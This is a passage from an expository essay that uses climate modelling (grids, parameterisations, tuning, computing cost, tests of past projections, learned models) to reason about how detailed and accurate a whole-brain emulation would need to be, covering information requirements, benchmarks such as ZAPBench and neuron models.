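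$$4\sigma T^3 = 4 \times (5.67 \times 10^{-8}) \times 255^3 \approx 3.8 \text{ watts per square metre per degree}$$

where $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. If nothing else changed, the planet would therefore have to warm by about 1°C to restore the balance. But other things do change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and clouds may thin out or spread. Climate modellers need their large models mostly for these responses.

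(The starting state does matter for the next few years, because the ocean changes slowly. Natural swings can also hide a warming trend for a decade or so.)

### Inside a climate model

Modellers first divide the atmosphere and ocean into boxes. A grid with 100 km spacing has about 51,000 columns over the Earth's surface, and 50 layers of air make 2.5 million boxes. The computer stores an average temperature, pressure, humidity and wind for each box.

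The update rule comes mostly from physics. For a kilogram of air with velocity $\mathbf{u}$, Newton's second law is

$$\frac{d\mathbf{u}}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p - 2\boldsymbol{\Omega}\times\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{F}$$

The terms on the right are the push from high pressure towards low pressure ($\rho$ is the density of the air), the sideways deflection due to the Earth's rotation $\boldsymbol{\Omega}$, gravity, and friction. Other equations track mass, heat and water, and the sunlight and infrared radiation that each layer absorbs and emits. The computer uses the equations to calculate how every box changes over a short time step, updates the boxes, and repeats.

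Many important things are smaller than a box. In a box with an average relative humidity of 90%, the uniform air of the model would contain no cloud, whereas real air has damp patches where cloud forms. The modeller therefore adds a parameterisation, a formula that estimates the average effect of what the grid misses. A simple one, associated with the Swedish meteorologist Hilding Sundqvist, gives the cloudy fraction of the box as

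$$C = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-H}{1-H_0}}$$

where $H$ is the average humidity and $H_0$ is the average at which the first cloud appears. If $H_0$ is 80%, then a humidity of 90% gives 29% cloud cover. If $H_0$ is 70%, it gives 42%. Similar formulas stand in for thunderstorms, the drag of small mountains and mixing in the ocean.

A formula like this always gives the same answer for the same averages, but many different arrangements of small eddies can have the same averages. Palmer argues that parameterisations should therefore include some randomness. Weather forecasters first tried this in 1999, and most of their models now include it, though many climate models still don't.

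No physics textbook gives the right value of $H_0$, so modellers tune such numbers against observations. They have little room for error. The Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects about 30% of it. A model that reflected 29% would absorb an extra 3.4 watts per square metre, almost as much as doubling carbon dioxide would trap. Modellers adjust the uncertain numbers, within plausible limits, until incoming energy balances outgoing energy and the model's climate looks like the real one. However, the errors in two numbers may cancel out in today's climate but not in a warmer one.

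### The price of detail

The atmosphere weighs about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> kg and contains about 10<sup>44</sup> molecules. That is 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> times the 3.6 trillion atoms simulated on the Chinese supercomputer.

A model that ignored molecules and tracked every cubic millimetre of air would still be infeasible. The smallest eddies near the ground are roughly a millimetre across, and the lowest 10 km of the atmosphere contains 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> cubic millimetres. The most detailed global model of the whole Earth system has about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> boxes of air, each 1.25 km across. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, ran it on 20,480 chips of JUPITER, a German supercomputer, and simulated 145.7 days per day of computing. A millimetre grid would have 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> times as many boxes and need time steps about a million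 times shorter, so one simulated day would take around 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> years on the same machine.

A finer grid needs a shorter time step, because the calculation goes wrong if air or waves can cross more than about one box in a single step. Halving the horizontal spacing therefore gives four times as many columns and twice as many steps, or eight times the work. Halving the thickness of the layers too would make it sixteen times. Going from 100 km to 1.25 km with the same layers multiplies the work by 80<sup>3</sup>, or about half a million.

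The extra detail lets the computer calculate large storm clouds directly. Earlier global models had to use a formula for the afternoon thunderstorms that form when the sun heats the land. Klocke and colleagues also included sea ice, vegetation, ocean plankton and the exchange of carbon between air, land and sea. The model's full state is about 790 billion numbers. At the speed they reached, simulating a century would take about eight months, although each timing run covered only three simulated hours.

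A coarser model takes less computing power to run but is not necessarily simpler. Klocke and colleagues point out that a model with a 40 km grid needs so many parameterisations that it becomes more complex than a model with a fine grid, and its parts are harder to separate and test.

### How well the approximations have worked

One of the most successful climate models, created by Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald in 1967, represented the whole atmosphere as a single column of air. Their program calculated how much radiation each layer absorbed and emitted, and changed its temperature accordingly. Wherever the air became much colder than the air below it, the program mixed heat upwards, as rising air does. It repeated these steps until the column stopped changing.

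According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021), doubling carbon dioxide from 300 to 600 parts per million in the model warmed the surface by 2.36°C, and halving it cooled the surface by 2.28°C. More carbon dioxide warmed the lower atmosphere but cooled the upper atmosphere. A brighter sun would have warmed both, so this pattern helps identify the cause of warming.

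*Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* attributes the one-column model's success to three ingredients: a tight link between surface and air temperatures, a reasonably realistic treatment of radiation, and an assumption of fixed relative humidity. Under that assumption, warmer air in the model held more water vapour, which nearly doubled the warming. Manabe and Wetherald left out winds, oceans and continents but kept the processes that matter most for estimating the warming.

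Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1979 the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, known as the Charney report, put its most probable value near 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. In 2013 the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Its latest full assessment, in 2021, narrowed this to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

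The range shrank by half in 42 years. (The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, since the IPCC uses "likely" for a chance of at least two in three and the Charney group didn't define its range that way.) Over the same period, the fastest computers became about three billion times faster, but computing power alone did little to narrow the range. Much of the eventual narrowing came from evidence from past climates, observed warming and detailed studies of clouds.

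Low clouds are the main reason for the slow progress. They reflect sunlight, so the planet warms more if they thin out and less if they spread. CliMA (2017), a climate-modelling group led from Caltech, summarises a 2017 study of the problem by the climate scientist Tapio Schneider and colleagues. The motions that control low clouds are tens of metres across, while climate models at the time had grid cells 50 to 100 km wide. Even on optimistic assumptions about computers, the researchers didn't expect a global model that resolves these clouds before the 2060s. The models' estimates of how much carbon dioxide would bring 2°C of warming ranged from 470 to nearly 600 parts per million.

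The 1.25 km model doesn't remove this difficulty. A 25-metre grid is 50 times finer, so it would take 125,000 times the computation even with the same number of vertical layers. JUPITER would need more than two years to simulate a day. The CliMA summary proposes the more practical approach of simulating clouds in full detail in a few areas, each the size of a single grid box, and using the results to improve the formulas in the global model.

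A more direct test is to compare past projections with the temperatures that followed. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) did this in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* for 17 projections from models published since 1970. They preferred this to checking models against earlier temperatures, which modellers may have used in tuning. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

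Some of the others had failed to predict human behaviour rather than the climate. A projection depends on how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people will emit, and physics can't supply that. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance due to outside causes:

$$\text{implied response} = 3.7 \times \frac{\text{change in temperature}}{\text{change in forcing}}$$

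A model that warmed by 0.9°C while the forcing rose by 1.85 watts per square metre would have a response of 1.8°C per doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. James Hansen's 1988 projections for high and medium emissions, for instance, overestimated warming but were consistent with observations after adjusting for the difference in forcing.

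The same comparison showed that some projections were accurate by luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the delay in warming while the ocean takes up heat, which made their temperature response rather high. They also left out every warming influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing low. The two errors largely cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right.

This is good evidence that climate models can predict global average temperature. It is much weaker evidence about rainfall in a particular valley.

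### Learned models and unfamiliar climates

GraphCast belongs to a newer kind of model, whose update rule comes from machine learning on past weather. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for climate, with 450 million fitted numbers, a grid of about 110 km, and eight layers of air. The model simulates about 1,500 years per day of computing, nearly 4,000 times as fast as the JUPITER run, though on a grid almost 90 times coarser. It conserves dry air and moisture exactly and reproduces the temperature trends of the past 80 years.

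*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves the usual equations for large-scale winds and uses a neural network in place of the parameterisations.

A learned climate model used to project the next century has to work in a climate unlike the one it was trained on. NeuralGCM's developers acknowledge that it doesn't extrapolate to substantially different climates. ACE2 responds less realistically when sea temperature and carbon dioxide are changed separately. The two rose together in the historical record, so the data give a learned model little information for separating their effects.

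Palmer describes a similar failure in weather forecasting. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig ran pairs of forecasts whose starting conditions were a thousand times closer together than usual. The differences grew quickly in a physics-based model but hardly grew in Pangu-Weather, the learned model that Vonich and Hakim later used as a check. Palmer's explanation is that small-scale errors in the training data are already about as large as they can get, so the model could not learn how they grow. If GraphCast has the same fault, the 33-day result may overstate how predictable the atmosphere is.

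Physics-based models can also fail in a new climate, because their tuned formulas are based on the current one. But the equations of motion and the laws of radiation will still hold, so less of the model can fail.

### Adequate for what?

None of these models is accurate in every respect, and modellers know that some of their assumptions are false. The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, therefore argues that people should ask whether a model is adequate for a purpose rather than whether it is correct. Her main definition is that a model is adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if that use is very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes the users, their method and their circumstances.

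On this view, the same model can be good for one purpose and useless for another. A climate model that treats the ocean as a still slab of water can't be used to predict how currents will change, even if it predicts average temperature well. A more accurate model isn't always better, because it may take too long to run or be too complicated for anyone to extract an explanation from it. Climate scientists already work somewhat like this. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose? (2022)* describes how they gave some recent models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but kept them for some other variables.

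The philosopher Joel Katzav objected that we usually cannot tell whether a climate model is adequate for predicting long-term change to within a stated error. At most one emissions scenario will happen, and by the time the prediction for it can be checked, it will be too late for that prediction to be useful. He would instead judge models by whether their results are real possibilities, which are roughly outcomes we have no good reason to rule out.

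Parker replies that finding real possibilities is itself a purpose, and that scientists who can't establish a model's adequacy for a hard purpose should look for an easier one. This preserves the definition, but Katzav still has a point, because people who build sea walls want to know more than what is possible. In practice, scientists test models indirectly, on past climates or single components, and then have to argue that success on these tests carries over to the future.

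The people who produce data are often not the people who use them. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from research on microbes to argue that this separation can stop adequacy for a purpose from being a good way to evaluate the processed data. Brain maps could easily have the same problem. A team tracing neurons for a study of vision may never record something that a later emulation needs.

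### From climates to brains

Some of this applies well to brains. If brains are chaotic, an emulation will soon produce different spikes from the original, just as two runs of a climate model produce different storms. This needn't count as failure, because the emulation could keep the person's temperament and habits, which are more like climate than weather, even if its exact train of thought differed. Neuroscientists can also use parameterisations, replacing thousands of ion channels with a formula for the whole cell. They can work out that formula by simulating a small piece of tissue in detail.

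Parker's view also fits the distinction between emulation and simulation. She says a model's purpose can include how it gets its results, such as predicting an event for roughly the right reasons. Someone who wants an emulation has this kind of purpose, so the lucky cancellation in the 1970s climate models wouldn't be good enough.

Brain modelers have far fewer reliable equations to work with than climate modelers. Physicists have tested the laws of fluid motion and radiation in laboratories for more than a century. Neuroscientists have good equations for a spike, but not for everything that changes a synapse over years. Climate models have a similar weakness in their vegetation, which Klocke and colleagues sort into at most 11 types of plant. Conservation laws are also less useful for checking a brain model. A climate model that creates water from nothing is plainly wrong, but a brain model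 could conserve energy perfectly and still lose the person's memories. Forecasters can also check their models against new weather every day, while the standard plan for emulation starts from a dead brain, which produces no new activity to check against.

The biggest difference is that a person's memories are particular facts, and averaging can destroy them. For example, a neuron might have four incoming synapses and fire when its total input reaches 5. If experience has given the synapses strengths of 3, 1, 1 and 3, the neuron fires when the first and last are active together, because the input is 6. In another person the strengths might be 1, 3, 3 and 1, and the same signals would add up to only 2. The average strength is 2 in both neurons. A model that kept only this average would calculate an input of 4 for any two active synapses, so its neuron would never fire in response to a pair.

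Climate models also contain particular facts, such as the positions of mountains. If all land were set to its average height, about 800 metres, the model would have no Himalayas and its Indian monsoon would be badly wrong, so modellers put in a measured map. An emulation would need an equivalent map of its synapses, with 10<sup>14</sup> or more strengths. That is over a hundred times as many numbers as the entire state of the 1.25 km Earth model.

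Those numbers would also have to match the person being emulated. Errors in the starting winds of a climate model hardly affect its thirty-year averages, because the atmosphere soon retains little trace of its starting state. A brain retains some effects of its past for a lifetime, so an error in the emulation's starting synapses could leave it with a false or missing memory.

Averages are still enough to answer many questions about brains, such as how a drug changes the overall rhythm of activity in the cortex. A model could answer those questions well without containing anyone's childhood memories.

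## Stating what the emulation must reproduce, and how closely

How much information a brain emulation needs depends on what it must reproduce and on the tolerance, which is how much the model may differ from the original and still count as a success. If a synapse's strength can take any value in a range, recording it exactly would require infinitely many digits, but a rough value takes only a few bits.

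### What a tighter tolerance costs

Rate-distortion theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded, gives the fewest bits that can describe a quantity without exceeding a permitted error. Suppose that synaptic strengths follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the average squared error in the recorded strengths may be at most $D$. Before anyone reads the record, the uncertainty about a strength is $\frac12\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. Afterwards, only the error is unknown. For a given average square, a bell-curve error has the greatest possible uncertainty, $\frac12\log_2(2\pi eD)$. The record must supply at least the difference:

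$$R = \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2) - \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi eD) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

A 10% error here means that the typical error is a tenth of the spread, $\sigma$, so $D = \sigma^2/100$. For 10<sup>14</sup> synapses the formula gives:

| Typical error, relative to the spread | Bits per synapse | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits (42 terabytes) |
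| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits (83 terabytes) |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 1.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits (125 terabytes) |

With a permitted error of 100%, the model can give every synapse the average strength, which takes no information about individual synapses. Each halving of the error then requires one more bit per synapse, so the choice between 10% and 1% changes the total by only a factor of two. The 4.7 bits per synapse from rat hippocampus would correspond to an error of about 4%. Measuring synapses ten times more accurately, however, may be much harder than storing twice as much data.

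Adding new kinds of variable can require far more bits. If the model also needed a hundred independent chemical concentrations at each synapse, each to within 10%, the total would rise to about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits. Listing the brain's 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> protein molecules at 50 bits each would take 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> bits, nearly 200 million times as many as the synaptic strengths require.

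The formula limits the average error in the synapses, not the error in behaviour. Suppose a scan records 99% of the synapses perfectly and misses the other 1%, so the model gives those the average strength. The average squared error is $\sigma^2/100$, the same as if every synapse were off by 10% of $\sigma$, but this scan has lost a trillion synapses completely. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that missing synapses could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does, and they cite evidence of such omissions in the map of a fruit-fly larva's brain. Nobody knows how much error of either kind a person's memories could survive, so any figure such as 10% is a guess.

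### From a parts list to a particular person

Sandberg and Bostrom list nine possible goals, from an inventory of the brain's parts to the survival of the person:

| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Parts list | An inventory of all the objects at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has a counterpart in the model |
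| Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and ability to learn |
| Individual emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other brain's, with most of its memories and skills |
| Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role such as a normal job; at the limit, people who knew the person can't tell the two apart |
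| Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| Personal identity emulation | The emulation really is a continuation of the original person |

They don't count a parts list, scan or database as an emulation, although neuroscientists would find all three useful. They mostly set aside the last three goals because these are hard to define and test, and because it isn't obvious whether a successful individual emulation would automatically achieve them.

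The biggest change in the information required comes between a generic human brain and a particular one. In a generic brain no single synapse has a correct value, and only the overall pattern has to be realistic. A modeller could draw each strength at random from the right bell curve. Compared with any real person, this model would have an average squared error of $2\sigma^2$, twice as bad as giving every synapse the average strength. That makes the distance from one person's synapses a poor measure of success for a generic brain. (Random draws wouldn't give the model a language either. It would have to learn one, as a child does.)

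For an individual emulation the synapses do have correct values, but Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion is loose. An emulation that had lost nine-tenths of a woman's memories could still meet it by resembling her more than anyone else does, since nobody else has the remaining tenth. They add that it should keep "most" memories and skills, which could mean 51%. That might satisfy a neurologist studying the woman's epilepsy, but probably not the woman herself if she hoped to live on as the emulation. For animals they suggest a more practical standard: someone who knows the animal should be able to recognise it.

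### Chaos and noise

No model will match a brain's individual spikes for long. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work showing that even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, and an experiment in which stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed. If a small disturbance doubled every 50 milliseconds, for example, a model that started with an error of one part in a million would be completely wrong after about a second.

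Brains are also noisy. A synapse often releases nothing when a spike arrives, and the molecules it does release reach their targets partly by chance. A brain restarted from the same state would produce different spikes the second time. An emulation can't reasonably be required to match the brain more closely than those two runs would match each other. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

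This would probably preserve memories, because a memory that has lasted forty years can't depend on details that noise constantly scrambles.

However, noise varies from moment to moment, while a wrong parameter is wrong every time. Suppose a synapse releases its chemical on 50% of spikes, but the model sets the rate at 45%. The difference would be undetectable on any one spike. Over 10,000 spikes, though, the real synapse releases about 5,000 times, give or take 50, and the model's releases about 4,500 times, so the gap is ten times the noise. The same thing happens if thousands of synapses on one neuron have small errors in the same direction.

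Errors like this seem to threaten character more than they threaten any single memory. Linssen and Koene mention the gene for COMT, a protein that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. Researchers have associated a common variant of the gene with better working memory, though the effect, if real, is small. A model with a slightly wrong dopamine response in every cell might produce ordinary spikes and still behave like a more anxious or less attentive person.

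The emulation's errors would have to stay below the noise both at each instant and when averaged over as many neurons, and as long a time, as the behaviour depends on. The time might be a fraction of a second for a reflex, but it could be years for temperament.

### The minimal brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take a different approach and define the least that a model must contain to count as an emulation at all. According to the project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a "minimal brain emulation" must:

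- include approximately all the neurons
- use an accurate connectome that shows individual synapses
- represent the different types of cell
- treat each neuron at least as a point, with no internal shape
- run at the timescale of spikes, which means about a millisecond

The website defines "whole brain" as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, while the full report puts the neuron threshold at 90%. The percentage may matter less than which neurons are missing. The human midbrain has well under a million dopamine neurons, about one in 100,000 of the brain's neurons, and losing most of them causes Parkinson's disease. A model could leave out all of them and still meet either threshold.

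Learning and neuromodulators aren't on the list. Schons, one of the report's authors, has a longer list that adds hormones and other modulatory systems, some cells that aren't neurons, and changes in wiring caused by activity. He says no existing model includes everything on it. The report rates existing models from 0 to 3 on ten scales. None scores highly on all ten, and some of the features don't appear in any model.

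A model can meet the minimum and still be badly wrong, for instance if it has the right wiring but the wrong synaptic strengths. Zanichelli and colleagues make this clear and treat faithfulness (how well the model's predictions match the real brain) as a separate quantity to measure.

They care about ingredients as well as results because outputs contain so little information. If the diary in their language-model example runs to 300 words a day for 50 years, it has 5.5 million words, or about 33 million characters. English carries roughly one bit per character, so the diary holds about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> bits. Recording 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic strengths to within 10% takes ten million times as many. The diary also holds less than the 10<sup>9</sup> bits that Landauer estimated people remember. An enormous number of different brains could have written the same diary, and a model trained on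 most of its pages might predict the rest very well without working like the brain that wrote them.

### Predicting recorded activity

Tests that compare a model with recordings of a brain have a similar weakness. The most comprehensive one for a vertebrate, *ZAPBench*, uses a six-day-old zebrafish. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) held the larva's head in place, left its tail free to move, and showed it nine kinds of visual scene over about two hours. The fish's neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. The team imaged the whole brain about once every 0.9 seconds and extracted the activity of 71,721 neurons.

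A model has to predict the next 32 frames, about half a minute, from either the last 4 frames or the last 256. Its score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and recorded activity across all neurons. Lueckmann and colleagues compared five models with two simple baselines. One repeats each neuron's recent average, and the other replays the neuron's average response to earlier showings of the same scene.

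The models mostly beat the baselines, but by less than one might hope. With only 4 frames to work from, just 53 of 120 runs beat the replay at the end of the half-minute. A model that worked directly on the video did best with 4 frames. With 256 frames, four of the five models were about equally good, and one of those four predicts each neuron only from its own past. A brain whose neurons had no effect on one another would be useless, so a model can score competitively without having the right mechanism.

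Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, later used an AI system to search for better programs. Their best model on this test adds a learned "global brain state" and separate adjustments for each neuron. The model learns a substitute for the wiring because the fish's connectome wasn't finished.

Even a perfect score would leave a lot unchecked. A frame every 0.9 seconds can't show individual spikes, and two hours is too short to test most long-term memory. The average can also hide failures in one region. Lueckmann and colleagues found that errors tended to be higher in the pallium, which is probably involved in learning and memory. They also don't know how low the error could go, because some of the activity is random and no model could predict it.

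Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an error below 0.02 for the next time step, but this is an error in estimated spike probabilities, whereas ZAPBench measures changes in brightness. The low error also doesn't by itself show that the model predicts well. If the average spike probability were 0.02, a model that always predicted zero would also have an error of 0.02.

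Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, could check a model's mechanism directly because they used a simulated zebrafish whose circuit they knew completely. The circuit has 36 units that turn visual motion into swimming commands. They used an AI search to write and test hundreds of candidate models. On new recordings of familiar scenes, the best model had about a tenth of the error of standard forecasting methods, but its error rose sharply when the fish saw a combination of movements that wasn't in the training data.

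The reason was visible in the model's connections. The model had largely missed the signals from one visual area to the next, and relied instead on connections within the second area that don't exist in the real circuit. When the researchers raised all the activity to a high level and let it settle, the model oscillated in a way the real circuit didn't.

They then repeated the search with information about the circuit's layout, including which connections existed but not how strong they were. The best model from this search correctly identified which connections excite and which inhibit, and got their relative strengths about right. Its connectivity error was less than a thirtieth of the earlier model's. This is encouraging for plans to combine a connectome with recordings. Still, the simulated fish is tiny, and the researchers could see every unit without measurement noise, which nobody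 can do in a real brain.

The same study found that a prediction test can also reject a correct model. Without the visual input, the true circuit's activity died away, so the circuit did worse than a baseline that repeated recent averages. A real fish also responds to smells, sounds and touch that ZAPBench doesn't record.

### Interfering with the brain, and giving it a body

Researchers can look for wrong mechanisms in a model by silencing or stimulating neurons and checking whether the model responds as the animal does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that such experiments in the worm *C. elegans* suggest that many fast effects of one neuron on another involve neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act outside synapses. A model built only from the worm's synapses could fit ordinary recordings but fail to predict how the worm responds in these experiments.

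There are too many possible experiments to run them all. The ZAPBench fish has 2.6 billion pairs of recorded neurons, and stimulating one pair per second would take about 80 years. Such tests can therefore miss errors that appear only in untried combinations. They also tend to miss slow changes, because researchers usually watch the response for only seconds or minutes.

Connecting the model to a real or simulated body tests whether small errors build up, because the model's movements change what it senses next. An error too small to matter in a half-minute forecast can grow until the animal walks in circles. But many different controllers can make the same body walk, so lifelike movement alone, as in videos of emulated fruit flies, is weak evidence that the brain model is right.

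One could also question a human emulation. Linssen and Koene suggest giving the person a large set of standard psychological tests before the scan, then giving the emulation the same ones. These would cover memory, planning, language and motor skill, along with questions about personal memories. The aim is to match the person's results, so the emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. They recommend testing soon after the emulation starts, since life without a biological body might well change anyone's personality.

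If an emulation correctly answers 300 memory questions chosen at random from all those the original could have answered, we can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the full set, but it could still have lost thousands of memories. A very thorough imitation might also pass such a test without working like a brain, so Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient.

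### Artificial brains with known answers

The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes whole-brain emulation, plans to run a Brain Emulation Challenge that uses the same principle as the simulated zebrafish. According to its *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the organisers generate an artificial brain in software and produce the data that scientists would get by studying it. Entrants try to reconstruct the brain from the data, and the organisers compare each attempt with the original. In December 2025, as the Challenge approached its launch, the foundation said that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

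This would show where a reconstruction went wrong, which is very hard to discover with real tissue. If a method fails on artificial tissue with clean data, it is unlikely to succeed on a real brain. Success is harder to interpret, because the artificial brain contains only the biology its designers thought to include. If real memories depend on some process inside the cell that the designers left out, every entrant could get full marks using methods that would miss that process. Because the Challenge tests methods, a good result also wouldn't guarantee that a later emulation of a particular person was accurate.

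### An emulation that someone can use

An accurate model may still be too slow to use. Schons describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China with 86 billion simplified neurons and guessed connections. It ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. At that rate, an hour's conversation would take five days. Slowness matters less if the emulation runs in a simulated world slowed to match, but it rules out controlling a robot or talking normally to a relative.

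Speed also trades off against accuracy. Linssen and Koene note that halving the time step typically doubles the computation, but too long a step can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. Similarly, storing each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 64 saves a lot of memory but adds rounding errors.

Most uses also require learning. An emulation with fixed synapses might recall its childhood but soon forget a new conversation. If the synapses can change, the rules for changing them must also be accurate. A rule that strengthened synapses by an extra 0.01% every hour would have no visible effect in a half-minute test, but would more than double their strength in a year. Real brains have processes that counteract drift, and without them a model's activity might die out or grow into seizures.

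A long run of the emulation is hard to check against the original person, who in the standard plan died before the scan and whose brain would have changed during that time anyway. At most, we could require the emulation to change as a living person plausibly might. A goal that engineers could cost and test might therefore be a human emulation that correctly answers at least 297 of 300 randomly chosen questions about its past, talks at normal speed, learns a list of words about as fast as the original did, and can still do all of this after a simulated year.

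## Choosing the level of detail

Once engineers know what an emulation has to do, they must decide how much of the brain's detail to simulate. A network of simple neurons might be enough to answer questions about the person's childhood, or the model might have to include the proteins inside every synapse.

### Eleven levels

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. Level 1 is the coarsest. From level 4 onwards, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds more.

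| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and how the brain processes it, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, with the connections typical of the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes, and synapses whose state changes |
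| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages in each part of a cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes are inside the cell |
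| 10 | Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Coarser models require more understanding of how the brain works. Nobody could write a level 1 model of a person's memory without knowing how brains store and retrieve memories. A level 10 model requires little understanding beyond the mechanics of molecules, which scientists know fairly well, but it also needs the positions of an enormous number of molecules and a computer that can simulate how they all move. A coarse model needs far fewer facts, but they are complicated facts about what the brain's parts do rather than simple ones like a molecule's position.

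Level 11, which models quantum interactions, is probably unnecessary. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate that quantum states in a neuron last at most 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds, about one ten-billionth as long as a spike.

In an informal poll of the workshop participants on which level an emulation would need, most answers fell between levels 4 and 6. Two people were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need details from levels 8 or 9, because their builders wouldn't yet know what they could leave out, though later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, chemical signals inside cells and unreliable synapses contribute.

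That was the opinion of a small group in 2007, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts still disagree. Their own report focuses on roughly levels 4 and 5, and they call the choice of variables "a strictly empirical question".

### Two models of a neuron

The simple neuron with a single, leaky voltage goes by the name integrate-and-fire, and it is the most common choice at level 4. Its voltage $V$ obeys

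$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

where $I$ is the incoming current, $R$ is the cell's electrical resistance and $\tau$ is the time the voltage takes to leak most of the way back to its resting value. The equation doesn't produce the spike or the reset at the threshold. The programmer puts them in by hand.

At level 5, the spike comes from the ion channels. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the standard equations in 1952:

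$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{\text{Na}}\,m^3h\,(V - E_{\text{Na}}) - g_{\text{K}}\,n^4\,(V - E_{\text{K}}) - g_{\text{L}}\,(V - E_{\text{L}})$$

$C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The last three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each $g$ is the largest possible conductance, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that current would stop. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each drifts towards a value that depends on the voltage, for instance

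$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{m_\infty(V) - m}{\tau_m(V)}$$

A small rise in voltage opens the sodium gates. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more gates, and the voltage shoots up. Then the slower $h$ gates shut the sodium channels while potassium flows out, and the voltage falls again. To represent a neuron's shape, modellers split its dendrites (the branches that receive most of its input) into compartments, each with its own voltage and channels.

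Calculating a single spike with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations took eight hours on the hand-cranked machines of the 1950s. The equations need about 1,200 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, compared with 5 for the integrate-and-fire model.

### A competition to predict spikes

Simple models have done surprisingly well in direct tests. *How good are neuron models* (Gerstner and Naud, 2009) reviews a competition in which experimenters repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into a real neuron. Entrants saw the neuron's response to the first 38 seconds of the current and had to predict its spikes during the next 22 seconds.

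A predicted spike counted as a hit if it came within 4 milliseconds of a real one. The score also allowed for luck. If the neuron fires $N_n$ spikes in $T$ seconds and the model fires $N_m$, chance alone produces about $N_c = 2 \times 0.004 \times N_n N_m / T$ hits, and the score for $N_{\text{hit}}$ hits is

$$\Gamma = \frac{N_{\text{hit}} - N_c}{\tfrac12 (N_n + N_m)(1 - N_c/N_n)}$$

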